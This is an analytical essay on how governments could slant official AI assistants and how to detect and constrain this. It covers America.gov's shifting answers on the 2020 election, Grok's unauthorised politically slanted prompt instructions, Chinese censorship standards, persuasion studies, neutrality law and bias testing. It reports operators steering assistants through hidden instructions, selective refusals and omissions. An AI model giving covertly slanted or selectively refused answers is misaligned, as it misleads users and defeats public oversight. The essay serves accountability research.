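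Most likely, somebody tightened a rule about political questions on Tuesday, and the models then applied it unevenly. The timing suggests this but doesn't show a motive. An engineer might have wanted to keep a tool for passports and benefits out of political arguments and blocked plain facts by accident. The inflation answer fits this explanation, since someone trying to protect Trump from contradiction would be unlikely to let the chatbot reject his claim that Biden presided over the worst inflation ever. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought probability could explain it, but told Lotz that the guardrails might be shaping the output to match "what the president or his party wants".

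The White House said only that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information, which is compatible with every explanation. The GSA did not immediately answer questions from Axios about its guardrails, and the chatbot did not disclose its instructions when asked. Outsiders would need dated copies of the system prompt and guardrails to tell which explanation is right, along with a log showing which model wrote each reply and whether the reply was retrieved from storage. A well-run service would keep these records, so the GSA could probably resolve the question quickly by releasing them.

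### Other ways to change an answer

The election refusals drew attention because reporters had already seen the answers. A government that wanted to slant its assistant would be less likely to be noticed if it edited the pages the assistant draws on.

In November 2025, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its page on autism and vaccines to dispute the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, against the weight of the research. In December, the Environmental Protection Agency removed mention of fossil fuels from its page on the causes of climate change. An assistant that answered strictly from either page would repeat the new version even if nobody told it to be dishonest, and the page it linked to would support its answer.

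America.gov nevertheless named greenhouse gases as the cause of climate change when the Associated Press asked in September 2026, probably because other federal pages on climate science still do. Using many sources gives some protection, since an administration would have to edit many agencies' pages to remove a well-documented fact. But it could get the same result more easily by dropping the agencies that publish it from the list of sources, and users would still see a fluent answer with official links.

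Official text can also lag behind a president's wishes. Trump signed an order in 2025 to rebrand the Department of Defense, but a year later the chatbot still used the old name, which remains the legal one. If the department's staff replace the name on enough pages, the chatbot's answer will probably change too.

Choosing a model gives a government less precise control. The clearest American example is realfood.gov, a federal site that promotes the administration's dietary guidelines. In early 2026, it invited visitors to ask Grok about food. When Wired tested the tool that February, Grok suggested the long-standing figure of 0.8 grams of protein a day per kilogram of body weight, while the new guidelines recommend 1.2 to 1.6 grams. For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 56 grams compared with 84 to 112. The government had used a company's assistant without making it follow government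 advice. Users could get a second opinion, but they got it on a federal website and had no way to tell which number was official.

A false statement is the easiest of these changes to catch. Anyone who knows the truth can take a screenshot, and the operator then has to defend the statement or withdraw it. A refusal is harder to catch because it contains no claim to disprove and often has a respectable reason. Most people would accept a rule that a government chatbot shouldn't discuss politics, but they would be less happy to learn that the rule covered election results and not inflation figures.

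| What the government changes | What the user sees | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| It orders a false statement | A wrong answer | Compare the answer with a reliable source |
| It adds a refused topic | A polite refusal | Ask matching questions about each party, many times |
| It drops an agency from the sources | A normal answer with official links | Record which agencies' sites stop appearing |
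| It edits a page | An answer that matches its source | Compare the page with an archived copy |
| It changes the model | Perhaps a different tone or emphasis | Repeat a fixed set of questions every week |
| It stores answers for longer | An answer that was right last week | Reword the question and compare the replies |

The tests in the last column require patience more than special access. For example, a tester could ask America.gov whether the House had impeached Bill Clinton and whether it had impeached Donald Trump, 50 times each. If the chatbot refused the Clinton question twice and the Trump question 40 times, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The tester still couldn't tell whether an instruction, a guardrail or the model's training had caused it, but the operator would have a specific disparity to explain.

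A government would most likely slant answers to ordinary civic questions by leaving out information. If it disliked a benefit but couldn't persuade the legislature to abolish it, it could have its assistant explain the benefit accurately to people who ask for it by name, but never mention it to people who only describe their circumstances. Fact-checkers would find no errors in the assistant's answers, so exposing the policy would require testing what the assistant mentions unprompted.

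### Whether private assistants avoid the problem

Officials can pressure AI companies, though even a president can't rewrite ChatGPT's system prompt. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots deceived consumers by ranking Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. He demanded internal records about how the companies train their systems and decide what those systems produce. He also suggested that a company that distorts answers might lose its legal protection for content other people post.

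The case was weak. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, which American law protects strongly, and Bailey relied on one published test of six chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot declined to give a ranking in that test, yet Bailey sent Microsoft a letter too. He left that September for a senior post at the FBI.

Even a weak demand can influence a company. Lawyers have to read it, staff have to search for documents, and the cheapest way to avoid another letter is to have the assistant refuse questions about politicians. Nobody outside the company would know why the assistant had started refusing, so in this respect a private assistant is no easier to inspect than America.gov. However, Bailey had to publicly press four companies at once.

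The owner of a company can also do what critics suspect the White House of doing. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An executive at xAI, Musk's AI company, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company attributed this to another unauthorised change and started to publish Grok's system prompts. One of the two models behind America.gov therefore comes from a company that has twice admitted to politically slanted instructions, though it has also disclosed more about its prompts than the GSA has.

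In China, companies can't refuse government demands about what their assistants say. Rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to test models for this. A company has to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It also has to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second requirement prevents a company from having its model refuse all political questions, so the model has to discuss the political system in terms the authorities accept.

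In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) repeatedly asked four Chinese models and five American ones the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

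Some of this could come from the censored text that Chinese models learn from, rather than from rules about their output. Pan and Xu tried to separate these causes by questioning the models in both Chinese and English. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between languages, which suggests that companies also intervene directly. The evidence is indirect, though, since the companies don't publish their training methods.

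The damage seems to be confined to subjects the Chinese state cares about. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June 2026 tests, DeepSeek's model did about as well as Meta's on American voting rules in English. A Chinese model could probably tell someone in Ohio how to register to vote, but it would be a poor choice for a Chinese citizen who wanted to know how to complain about an official.

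### State media in the training data

A government can influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company. Models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and state media publish a lot of free text, while many independent newspapers charge for theirs. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in six studies.

Researchers found that about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open collection of training text shared distinctive passages with material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That share is small, but it is many times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers trained an open model further on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. This experiment is the best evidence in the series because it changed only the training text.

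When the team also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answers were more favourable to China's government. Across a larger group of countries, models gave more favourable answers about a government in its own language where the press was less free. The comparison between countries can't prove the cause, since languages differ in many other ways, but its results are consistent with the experiment.

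An assistant from a company that has had no contact with the Chinese government could still describe that government more favourably to a Chinese speaker in Toronto than to her English-speaking neighbour. An official assistant built on a rented model inherits the same tendency, though it should matter less when an official page answers the question.

When a democratic government publishes clear, free pages on benefits and voting, it helps future models learn the correct rules. Models can also learn any slant the government puts on those rules, and nobody can withdraw the text from a model that has already learned from it.

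### How far a slanted assistant could change opinions

Two large studies from December 2025 measured how much a chatbot can change political opinions when used to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in Science, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had the persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points. Over a third of the effect of a typical conversation remained a month later.

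The size of the model and personal details about the user affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Extra training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, and instructions alone made them as much as 27% more persuasive. A deployer who controls only the system prompt therefore has considerable power. The most effective instruction was to use many facts and pieces of evidence. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

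In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate support, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

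These figures overstate the effect a civic information assistant would have. The participants had agreed to discuss politics for several minutes, and the model was instructed to change their minds. Someone who asks America.gov how to replace a Social Security card reads a short answer and leaves. Opinions measured on a scale are also easier to change than votes, and in a real campaign the other side responds.

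A short answer can still do harm, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more effective than a persuasive message of about 200 words, so the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. But the message was written to persuade, on a subject where the reader had an opinion to change. A factual reply with one slanted adjective would presumably have far less effect, and neither study measured it.

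The number of people who see the answers matters as much as the effect on each person. In a Pew Research Center survey from October 2026, 8% of American voters had used a chatbot to look up election information. If a conversation had moved each of them 3.9 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, the average across all voters would have shifted by about 0.3 points. The true shift would be much smaller, because they used different assistants and few of those were trying to persuade them. The shift would grow if one official site became the usual place to ask.

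Even so, there are two reasons to take the risk seriously. First, people may be less skeptical of an official source. The participants in these experiments knew they were talking to an AI system that might argue with them, while someone on a government website expects plain information. Second, in both studies the AI systems persuaded people mainly by presenting facts. A government assistant can draw on many facts, all with official links, and can slant an answer by choosing among them without saying anything false.

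A refusal can also leave a false belief in place. In a 2024 Science experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. America.gov's first replies about the 2020 election were much shorter than those conversations, so they would probably have changed fewer minds. But they came from Trump's own administration, which supporters who doubt the result might trust more than a newspaper or a company in San Francisco.

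## Neutrality rules and independent control

A neutrality rule might seem the obvious protection against what happened at America.gov, which named the winner of the 2020 election, refused to name him and then named him again. But "neutral" can mean refusing political questions, treating each side equally, or stating established facts whoever they favour. Suppose someone asks an official assistant who won the 2020 US presidential election. Each meaning demands a different answer:

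| Meaning of neutrality | What the assistant answers | Where the rule works well |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse political questions | It declines, and perhaps links to an official record | Requests for advice on whom to vote for |
| Treat each side equally | Officials certified Joe Biden's victory, but Donald Trump says fraud cost him the election | Arguments about whether a policy is fair |
| State established facts | Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232 | Results, dates, laws and official figures |

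The first answer gives the user no information. It also rewards anyone who disputes a fact, because the dispute makes the fact "political" and the assistant stops stating it. The second answer gives a claim that failed in dozens of court cases the same standing as the certified result. Only the third gives people what they asked for, but it requires someone to decide which facts are established, which is easy for an election result but hard for the number of jobs a tax cut created.

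An assistant can treat parties equally and still answer plainly if its operator handles similar questions the same way instead of giving competing claims equal weight. For example, an assistant that names the winners of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections in the same way treats both parties equally. A good mandate would specify which approach applies to which kind of question, because a mandate that only requires neutrality leaves that choice to the operator.

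### The American procurement order

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Under the first principle, a model asked who won the 2020 presidential election should answer that Joe Biden did.

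The order binds agencies and applies to companies only through their contracts. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the system. Nobody else can enforce the order, so a person who gets a slanted answer from America.gov can't sue under it.

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and add a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles. The instructions expire on 11 December 2027, 11 months before the next presidential election, unless the budget director extends them.

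Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users and a channel for feedback. They may also ask for system prompts, details of training and the results of political bias tests. Vought suggests in a footnote that assistants for the public may need this additional scrutiny.

The most important gap for an official assistant is that these rules are aimed at the vendor. Neither document covers what an agency may write in its own system prompt or which pages it may drop from its sources. If the GSA ordered America.gov to avoid the 2020 election, Google and xAI would not have broken any contract term, because the slant would have come from their customer.

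The evidence of compliance also comes mostly from the companies. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that users' complaints usually go to the vendor instead of the government. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, so the old terms could last until about March 2027. Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning the budget office that Grok broke the order, citing its "white genocide" replies and others that seemed to cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. By her account, the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Although she was a party to the complaint, the episode is a reasonable test of the mandate, because the government had a well-documented case against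 a supplier and had not acted on it by March 2026.

Critics doubt that the order is neutral. The order gives one example of an ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and calls it an existential threat to reliable AI. The Brennan Center (2025) argued that the policy would make technology companies conform to the administration's ideology. R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* calls neutrality a worthy aim but doubts that governments can turn it into concrete, easily enforced rules.

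The order lets a vendor meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results. This is a better idea than the order's critics usually allow, because it is easier to settle whether users can see the instructions than to agree on what is neutral. Requiring the same disclosure from the agency that runs the assistant, as well as the company that supplies the model, would have answered most of the questions about America.gov.

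### The ban on federal propaganda

An older American rule does apply to what agencies themselves say. Since 1951, Congress has barred them from spending public money on "publicity or propaganda" it has not authorised. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, explains the version for the 2026 financial year in *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026). Officials who break the ban spend money they don't legally have, which can lead to suspension or dismissal. If they do so knowingly, they also risk a $5,000 fine and two years in prison.

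The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, reads the ban narrowly. GAO's *Executive Agencies—Communications about the 2019 Fourth of July Events* (2020) lists three forbidden categories: covert propaganda, which hides the government's role as the source; purely partisan material, which has no connection to the agency's official business; and self-aggrandisement, in which the agency praises itself. The ban does not require balance, and an agency breaks it only if its justification is "so palpably erroneous as to be unreasonable".

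Most ways to slant an official assistant would pass this test. America.gov openly belongs to the government, so its answers aren't covert. An answer that explains a benefit cut and leaves out every criticism still has an official purpose. A refusal contains no message that could count as propaganda. The ban would prohibit an assistant from telling people who ask about polling hours to support the president's party, and perhaps from adding praise for an agency to its answers about refunds.

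GAO can publish findings but can't punish anyone. In *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005), it found that the department had paid a commentator to discuss its school reforms without making sure audiences knew about the payment. Davis (2006) reported in *GAO Restates Criticism of Agency's Publicity Efforts* that the department disagreed. Prosecutors have apparently never brought a criminal case under the spending law. GAO's reviews are also slow. In March, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked GAO to add a second Homeland Security video to a still-unfinished review they had requested the previous autumn.

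A second watchdog, the Office of Special Counsel, polices federal employees' political activity. During the 2025 government shutdown, many departments posted website banners blaming Democrats in Congress. Newhouse (2026), in *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*, reported almost a year later that the office would not punish them, though it warned against "derogatory" messages. These banners are the closest precedent for a partisan sentence in an official assistant, and the office's response suggests that the people who wrote such a sentence would face little risk.

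Judges acted much faster before the November 2026 midterms. In October, Democrats sued over taxpayer-funded advertisements that promoted Trump, paid for partly through a $20 million Homeland Security contract. One ad reused a clip from his 2024 campaign. A judge in New York barred officials from airing the ads or spending more on them until 15 November, according to Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Using Taxpayer Funds for TV Ads* (2026). On 28 October, Judge Loren AliKhan in Washington issued another temporary order. She found that the Democratic National Committee would probably win its claim that the spending broke the propaganda ban, according to Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*.

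The protection ended soon after the vote. ABC News' *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads* (2026) reported on 25 November that AliKhan had refused to extend her order, as the New York judge had already done. The party argued that the ads could still harm it in December run-offs or the 2028 race, but the argument did not persuade her.

The New York order also required the government to remove three ads from official websites and social media. A court could presumably order the government to remove a campaign message from an official assistant on the same grounds. But the evidence would be harder to collect than it was for the ads, because an assistant writes a new answer for each person and the plaintiff would need to show what it had told many of them.

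### British impartiality and German neutrality

The people who run GOV.UK Chat are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code requires them to be politically impartial. In Britain, this means serving whichever government is in office equally well. Civil servants can help ministers explain and promote a policy, so impartiality doesn't require neutrality between the government and its critics. Under separate guidance, government communicators can't produce party-political material, and their publicity should be objective and explanatory.

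An official who slanted GOV.UK Chat towards the governing party could face discipline or dismissal. A civil servant who receives an improper order can complain to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, but a member of the public can't use that route. Ministers come under a different code, and what happens if they break it is up to the prime minister, who usually leads the party that would have gained from the slant.

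Before a general election, the Cabinet Office also tells departments to limit announcements and publicity. This is a convention, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. Departments can normally leave existing pages online and answer factual enquiries. This suits a website, whose text stays the same throughout the campaign. An assistant keeps writing new text, so its operator would also need to freeze the system prompt, the list of sources and the refused topics, except for urgent corrections.

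Referendums have a firmer rule. An act passed in 2000 bars ministers and publicly funded bodies from publishing material about a referendum in its last 28 days. The government could still spend £9.3 million on sending every household a leaflet in favour of staying in the European Union, because it did so before the 28 days began. The act also exempts material that people specifically ask for. Parliament wrote that exemption long before chatbots existed, but it might apply to an assistant's answers. If so, the strictest British rule on government publicity would not cover an official assistant. Parliament could close the gap with a short amendment.

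Germany goes further, with a constitutional duty of neutrality that binds ministers whenever they use the authority or resources of their office. The Federal Constitutional Court derives this duty from political parties' right to compete on equal terms. In 2020, the court ruled against Horst Seehofer, then interior minister, who had attacked the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) in an interview. He was free to give the interview as a politician, but publishing it on his ministry's website violated the party's rights.

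An official assistant is a government resource, just as that website is. If a German ministry's assistant repeated Seehofer's attack as its own answer, the AfD would have a strong case. The duty of neutrality still allows the government to explain its policies and state facts, so the assistant could say who won an election.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US procurement order | Agencies, and vendors through their contracts | The agency that buys the model | Loss of the contract and the cost of removal |
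| US propaganda ban | Agencies and their contractors | GAO reports; agencies discipline; prosecutors and courts occasionally act | Discipline, or a fine and prison for a knowing breach |
| Civil Service Code | British civil servants | Their department, with complaints to the Civil Service Commission | Discipline, up to dismissal |
| British pre-election guidance | Departments and their staff | The Cabinet Office and departments | None of its own |
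| British referendum law | Ministers and publicly funded bodies, for 28 days | Courts | None in the act |
| German state neutrality | Ministers and public bodies in their official role | Courts, when a party complains | A public ruling, or an order to stop |

The German rule is the only one in the table that gives rival parties, the people most likely to notice a slant, a clear right to go to court. The penalty looks mild, since the court usually just declares that the government broke the constitution. But a heavier penalty does little if the only people who can impose it work for the government that benefited.

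### Why American law binds the company more gently than people expect

The First Amendment stops the US government from restricting other people's speech, but it hardly limits what the government says itself. The law professor Greene (2022) examines this doctrine in *Government Counterspeech*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Supreme Court has written that the free speech clause "does not regulate government speech". This is sensible, because a health department couldn't run a campaign against smoking if it had to give tobacco companies equal time. But Greene notes that the doctrine also lets the government lie without legal consequences, on the doubtful assumption that voters will punish it.

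The government faces much tighter limits when it wants to change what a company says. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a state can't interfere with private speech to bring about its own idea of ideological balance. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (April 2026) reported a ruling that Attorney General Pam Bondi's demands for platforms to censor speech had violated the First Amendment. A law ordering ChatGPT to be politically neutral would face the same objection.

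The result is close to the opposite of what many people would want. The Constitution barely requires an official assistant to be neutral, though they expect it to be. It does protect a private company's right to have views, which may be partly why they chose that company's assistant.

This protection depends on courts treating a chatbot's output as speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that the output is speech, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what AI systems may tell people. The question isn't settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Even if courts eventually decide that they aren't, users would still have a right to receive information, which might protect some answers.

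The procurement order falls between the two kinds of case, because the government is choosing what to buy. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, writes that the government can't ban types of speech by law but may send a message through its spending. Senator Edward Markey (2025) called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged Google to fight it. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), treats whether the order is constitutional and whether its principles are good as separate questions.

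Much depends on which product the government tries to change. If Google configures one version of Gemini for federal agencies and leaves its public version alone, the government is a customer specifying what it wants. If agencies refuse to buy from Google until it changes the Gemini that everyone uses, they are using public money to control private speech. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a similar condition that required health charities to adopt an official policy on prostitution to receive federal grants. Trump seemed to want companies to change their public products too. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he encouraged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

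Companies can resist such pressure in court, at some cost. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) describes a federal judge's decision in August for Anthropic against the Department of War. Calvert takes it as a warning about officials who call businesses national security threats on flimsy grounds and attack them on social media. A company that depends on federal contracts may decide that complying is cheaper.

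Greene thinks government speech should have limits. He proposes judging it by its purpose, its distance from an official's personal views, the alternatives people have, its openness about its source, its effect on elections, and whether it singles out particular people or groups. He admits that judges might find this unmanageable, but suggests that officials could use it to guide their own conduct.

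America.gov's first answer about 2020 does well by these standards because it corrected a false belief, came openly from the government, and concerned an election that was already over. An assistant that slipped praise for a candidate into its voting instructions would fail two of them, those for purpose and elections. Greene argues that if the First Amendment limits government speech at all, it must forbid public support for a favoured candidate. He also argues that a slanted government website matters less when people can easily look elsewhere. The same answer therefore becomes more dangerous if one official portal replaces the other sources.

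The asymmetry also gives Congress an easy remedy, because a law requiring federal agencies to be neutral would limit only the government's own speech. Congress can't order private assistants to be neutral, but it could require America.gov to state certified election results, publish its instructions and treat parties equally.

### How to measure neutrality

An enforcer needs a way to tell whether an assistant has broken the rule. Anthropic published one of the best-known tests in November 2025. It sends a model pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as one to argue that the Democrats' healthcare policy is better and another to argue that the Republicans' is. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering essays, humour, analysis and other tasks.

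Another language model then compares the two replies, checking whether they are equally detailed and willing, whether each acknowledges the opposing view, and whether either is a refusal. This comparison is useful because no one has to decide which party is right. If one reply is three warm paragraphs and the other is three grudging bullet points, the two sides were treated differently.

On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. These models are now old, and the top five scores are close enough that different topics or a different grader might change their order. Anthropic used its own Claude as the main grader, though it published the method and checked the results with other models.

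Grok's high score on a single test guarantees little. Earlier that year, xAI twice had to remove politically slanted instructions from its chatbot. An assistant can become slanted the day after it tests as even-handed, so tests of an official assistant need to use the finished product and run about once a week.

A total score also doesn't show the direction of the errors. At 95%, roughly 68 of the 1,350 pairs are uneven. If 34 favour each party, the model is inconsistent but not clearly biased, whereas if all 68 favour the same party, it has a political slant. A regulator should therefore publish the count for each party.

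The test is also limited to topics from American politics. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III, but refused to write one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A test that compared only Democrats with Republicans would have missed this difference.

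Paired requests measure equal treatment rather than truth, which is their most serious limit for civic information. If a tester asks for one essay arguing that Biden won in 2020 and another arguing that Trump did, a model that writes two equally convincing essays gets a perfect score. That may be acceptable in a writing tool, but an official assistant should not present the two claims as equals.

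Official assistants need different pairs of test questions. A tester could ask how to register to vote in Ohio, once as a Republican and once as a Democrat, and the two answers should contain the same rules. The tester could also ask about established facts that embarrass each party, and count errors and refusals separately. With 300 questions about each party, a gap between refusal rates of 10% and 20% would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The hard part is choosing facts that are equally awkward for both parties, so the parties could nominate questions, and independent experts could remove any without a clear answer.

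### Published instructions and a record of changes

Tests can detect a slant, but they can't show who caused it. Publishing the system prompt would help, as would a change log that records each new version, when it took effect, who approved it and why. The log should also cover changes to the guardrails, sources and model, because an operator could slant the answers without changing the prompt.

Britain keeps GOV.UK Chat's prompts secret to make attacks harder. Canada's digital service develops AI Answers in a public code repository that includes the model's instructions. The repository keeps dated earlier versions, so it works as a change log, though its main purpose is to help programmers.

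| | GOV.UK Chat | AI Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Public | Public |
| System prompt | Secret | Public, with the code |
| Dated changes to the prompt | Not public | Visible in the repository |
| Accuracy | Overall figures from the agency's own tests | Results for each of three trials |

Canada's example weakens the British argument that secrecy is necessary but doesn't refute it, because AI Answers began as a small trial and a service with millions of users would attract more attempts to manipulate it. Britain could address its concern by publishing the instructions on tone, sources and political topics while withholding the examples of attacks, since few attackers would gain much from knowing that an assistant must treat parties equally.

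A government could also publish a false or incomplete prompt. One protection is to publish a digital fingerprint of the full prompt every time it changes. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and changing one word produces a different code. The public couldn't read the secret parts of the prompt, but an auditor could later check whether the text the agency handed over matched the fingerprint from a particular day. The auditor would still need access to the live system to confirm that it had used that text.

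Even a complete and honest prompt wouldn't explain every answer, because much depends on the model's training and the search results. But it would settle whether officials had ordered a particular slant, which is what most people wanted to know about America.gov.

### Audits by someone outside the government

An auditor can inspect what the operator won't publish. This proved useful in New York City, where the comptroller's auditors asked for test records for the MyCity chatbot and found that the city had very little to show them. National audit offices in Britain, Canada and the United States can already examine government departments, so auditing an official assistant would not require a new institution.

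The auditor should be able to see every version of the prompt, a sample of conversations with personal details removed, and the log of which model and sources produced each answer. It should also be able to question the assistant without the operator knowing, since an operator that recognises the auditor could give it better answers. During an election campaign, it should publish its findings within weeks. An ordinary audit takes many months, which is acceptable for reviewing costs but too slow to be of use when a slant appears in the last fortnight before a vote.

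Independence is a matter of degree here too. In March 2026, GAO had only an acting head. The president nominates the permanent head for a single 15-year term, from candidates that a commission of congressional leaders recommends. The long term makes the head hard to pressure once appointed, but the choice gives the president some influence. An audit is also worth much more if a court or legislature has to act on it. In *Unmasking Uncle Sam*, Grygiel and Sager (2020) describe a congressional investigation which found that American state broadcasters had illegally targeted people in the United States with social media advertisements at least 860 times, and they complain that such violations have no meaningful legal consequences.

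### The Wahl-O-Mat

Since 2002, Germany has had a publicly run tool, the Wahl-O-Mat, that helps people compare their views with the parties' programmes. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 statements and mark those that matter most to them. The tool ranks parties by how closely their positions match the user's. People used it more than 20 million times before the 2021 federal election, so a state-run tool can reach a large audience even on a subject as sensitive as voting.

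Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that compares users' views with the positions of political parties. The agency belongs to the interior ministry, so it isn't fully independent of the government, but a board of members of parliament from different parties monitors its political balance. Young voters draft the tool's statements with academics and agency staff. The parties then state and explain their own positions, so no official has to describe what an opposition party believes. The calculation that matches users with parties is simple enough for anyone to check by hand.

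The tool still turned out to be unfair. Before the European election of May 2019, users could compare themselves with no more than eight parties at a time, although about 40 were standing. Volt, a small pro-European party, argued that people would pick the parties they already knew, so someone who agreed with Volt on nearly everything might never find out.

On 20 May, six days before the vote, the Cologne Administrative Court agreed. It held that the limit disadvantaged lesser-known parties and violated their right to equal opportunity, and it ordered the agency to stop offering the tool in that form. The agency took it offline. Three days later, the two sides settled during the appeal. The tool returned before election day, and the agency agreed to let users compare all the parties in future.

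Nobody had to prove that the agency wanted to help the large parties. A design choice that seemed to be about screen space had a political effect, and the people it harmed noticed before the agency did. An official assistant could easily make the same mistake if someone asks which parties are standing and it lists only the five largest to keep the answer short.

The case went quickly because Volt had a legal right to equal treatment and could take the agency to court itself, and because every user could see the evidence. A government could copy these conditions, although the visibility of the evidence is where an AI assistant differs most. A rule that limits users to eight parties works the same way every time, whereas an assistant might mention Volt in 60% of its answers and the Social Democrats in 95%. A court would need hundreds of answers to see the pattern. A law that gave parties a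 right to sue should therefore also give them access to the operator's test results and change log.

The remedy also kept everyone from using the Wahl-O-Mat for three days in the last week of the campaign, including people who would have compared only the main parties. Shutting down an official assistant at that point in a campaign could leave people without help with finding a polling place or voting by post. A judge should be able to order a smaller correction, such as replacing the disputed answers with a link to the official list of candidates.

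### Who could run an assistant at arm's length

The simplest way to stop ministers from writing the system prompt is to give the assistant to a body they can't instruct. Britain's Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, already answers to Parliament, which funds it. It could run an assistant for questions about voting while the Government Digital Service kept benefits and tax. This division would put the strongest protection where a governing party has most to gain from biased answers, without requiring a new body for routine subjects such as driving licences.

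Such independence can erode without anyone giving a direct order. A 2022 act allowed British ministers to write a strategy statement that the Electoral Commission must take into account. In the United States, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting was set up to protect broadcasters from political control. Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of its funding in July 2025, after Trump accused public broadcasters of bias, and the corporation began to close the following month. An operator that fears losing its funding may avoid subjects that annoy the government, and users would see only a polite refusal.

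Funding for a fixed period longer than one parliament would reduce that pressure, as would requiring appointments to have support from more than one party. Both would make interference slower and more public than a quiet change to a system prompt, although a determined majority could still repeal the law that created the body.
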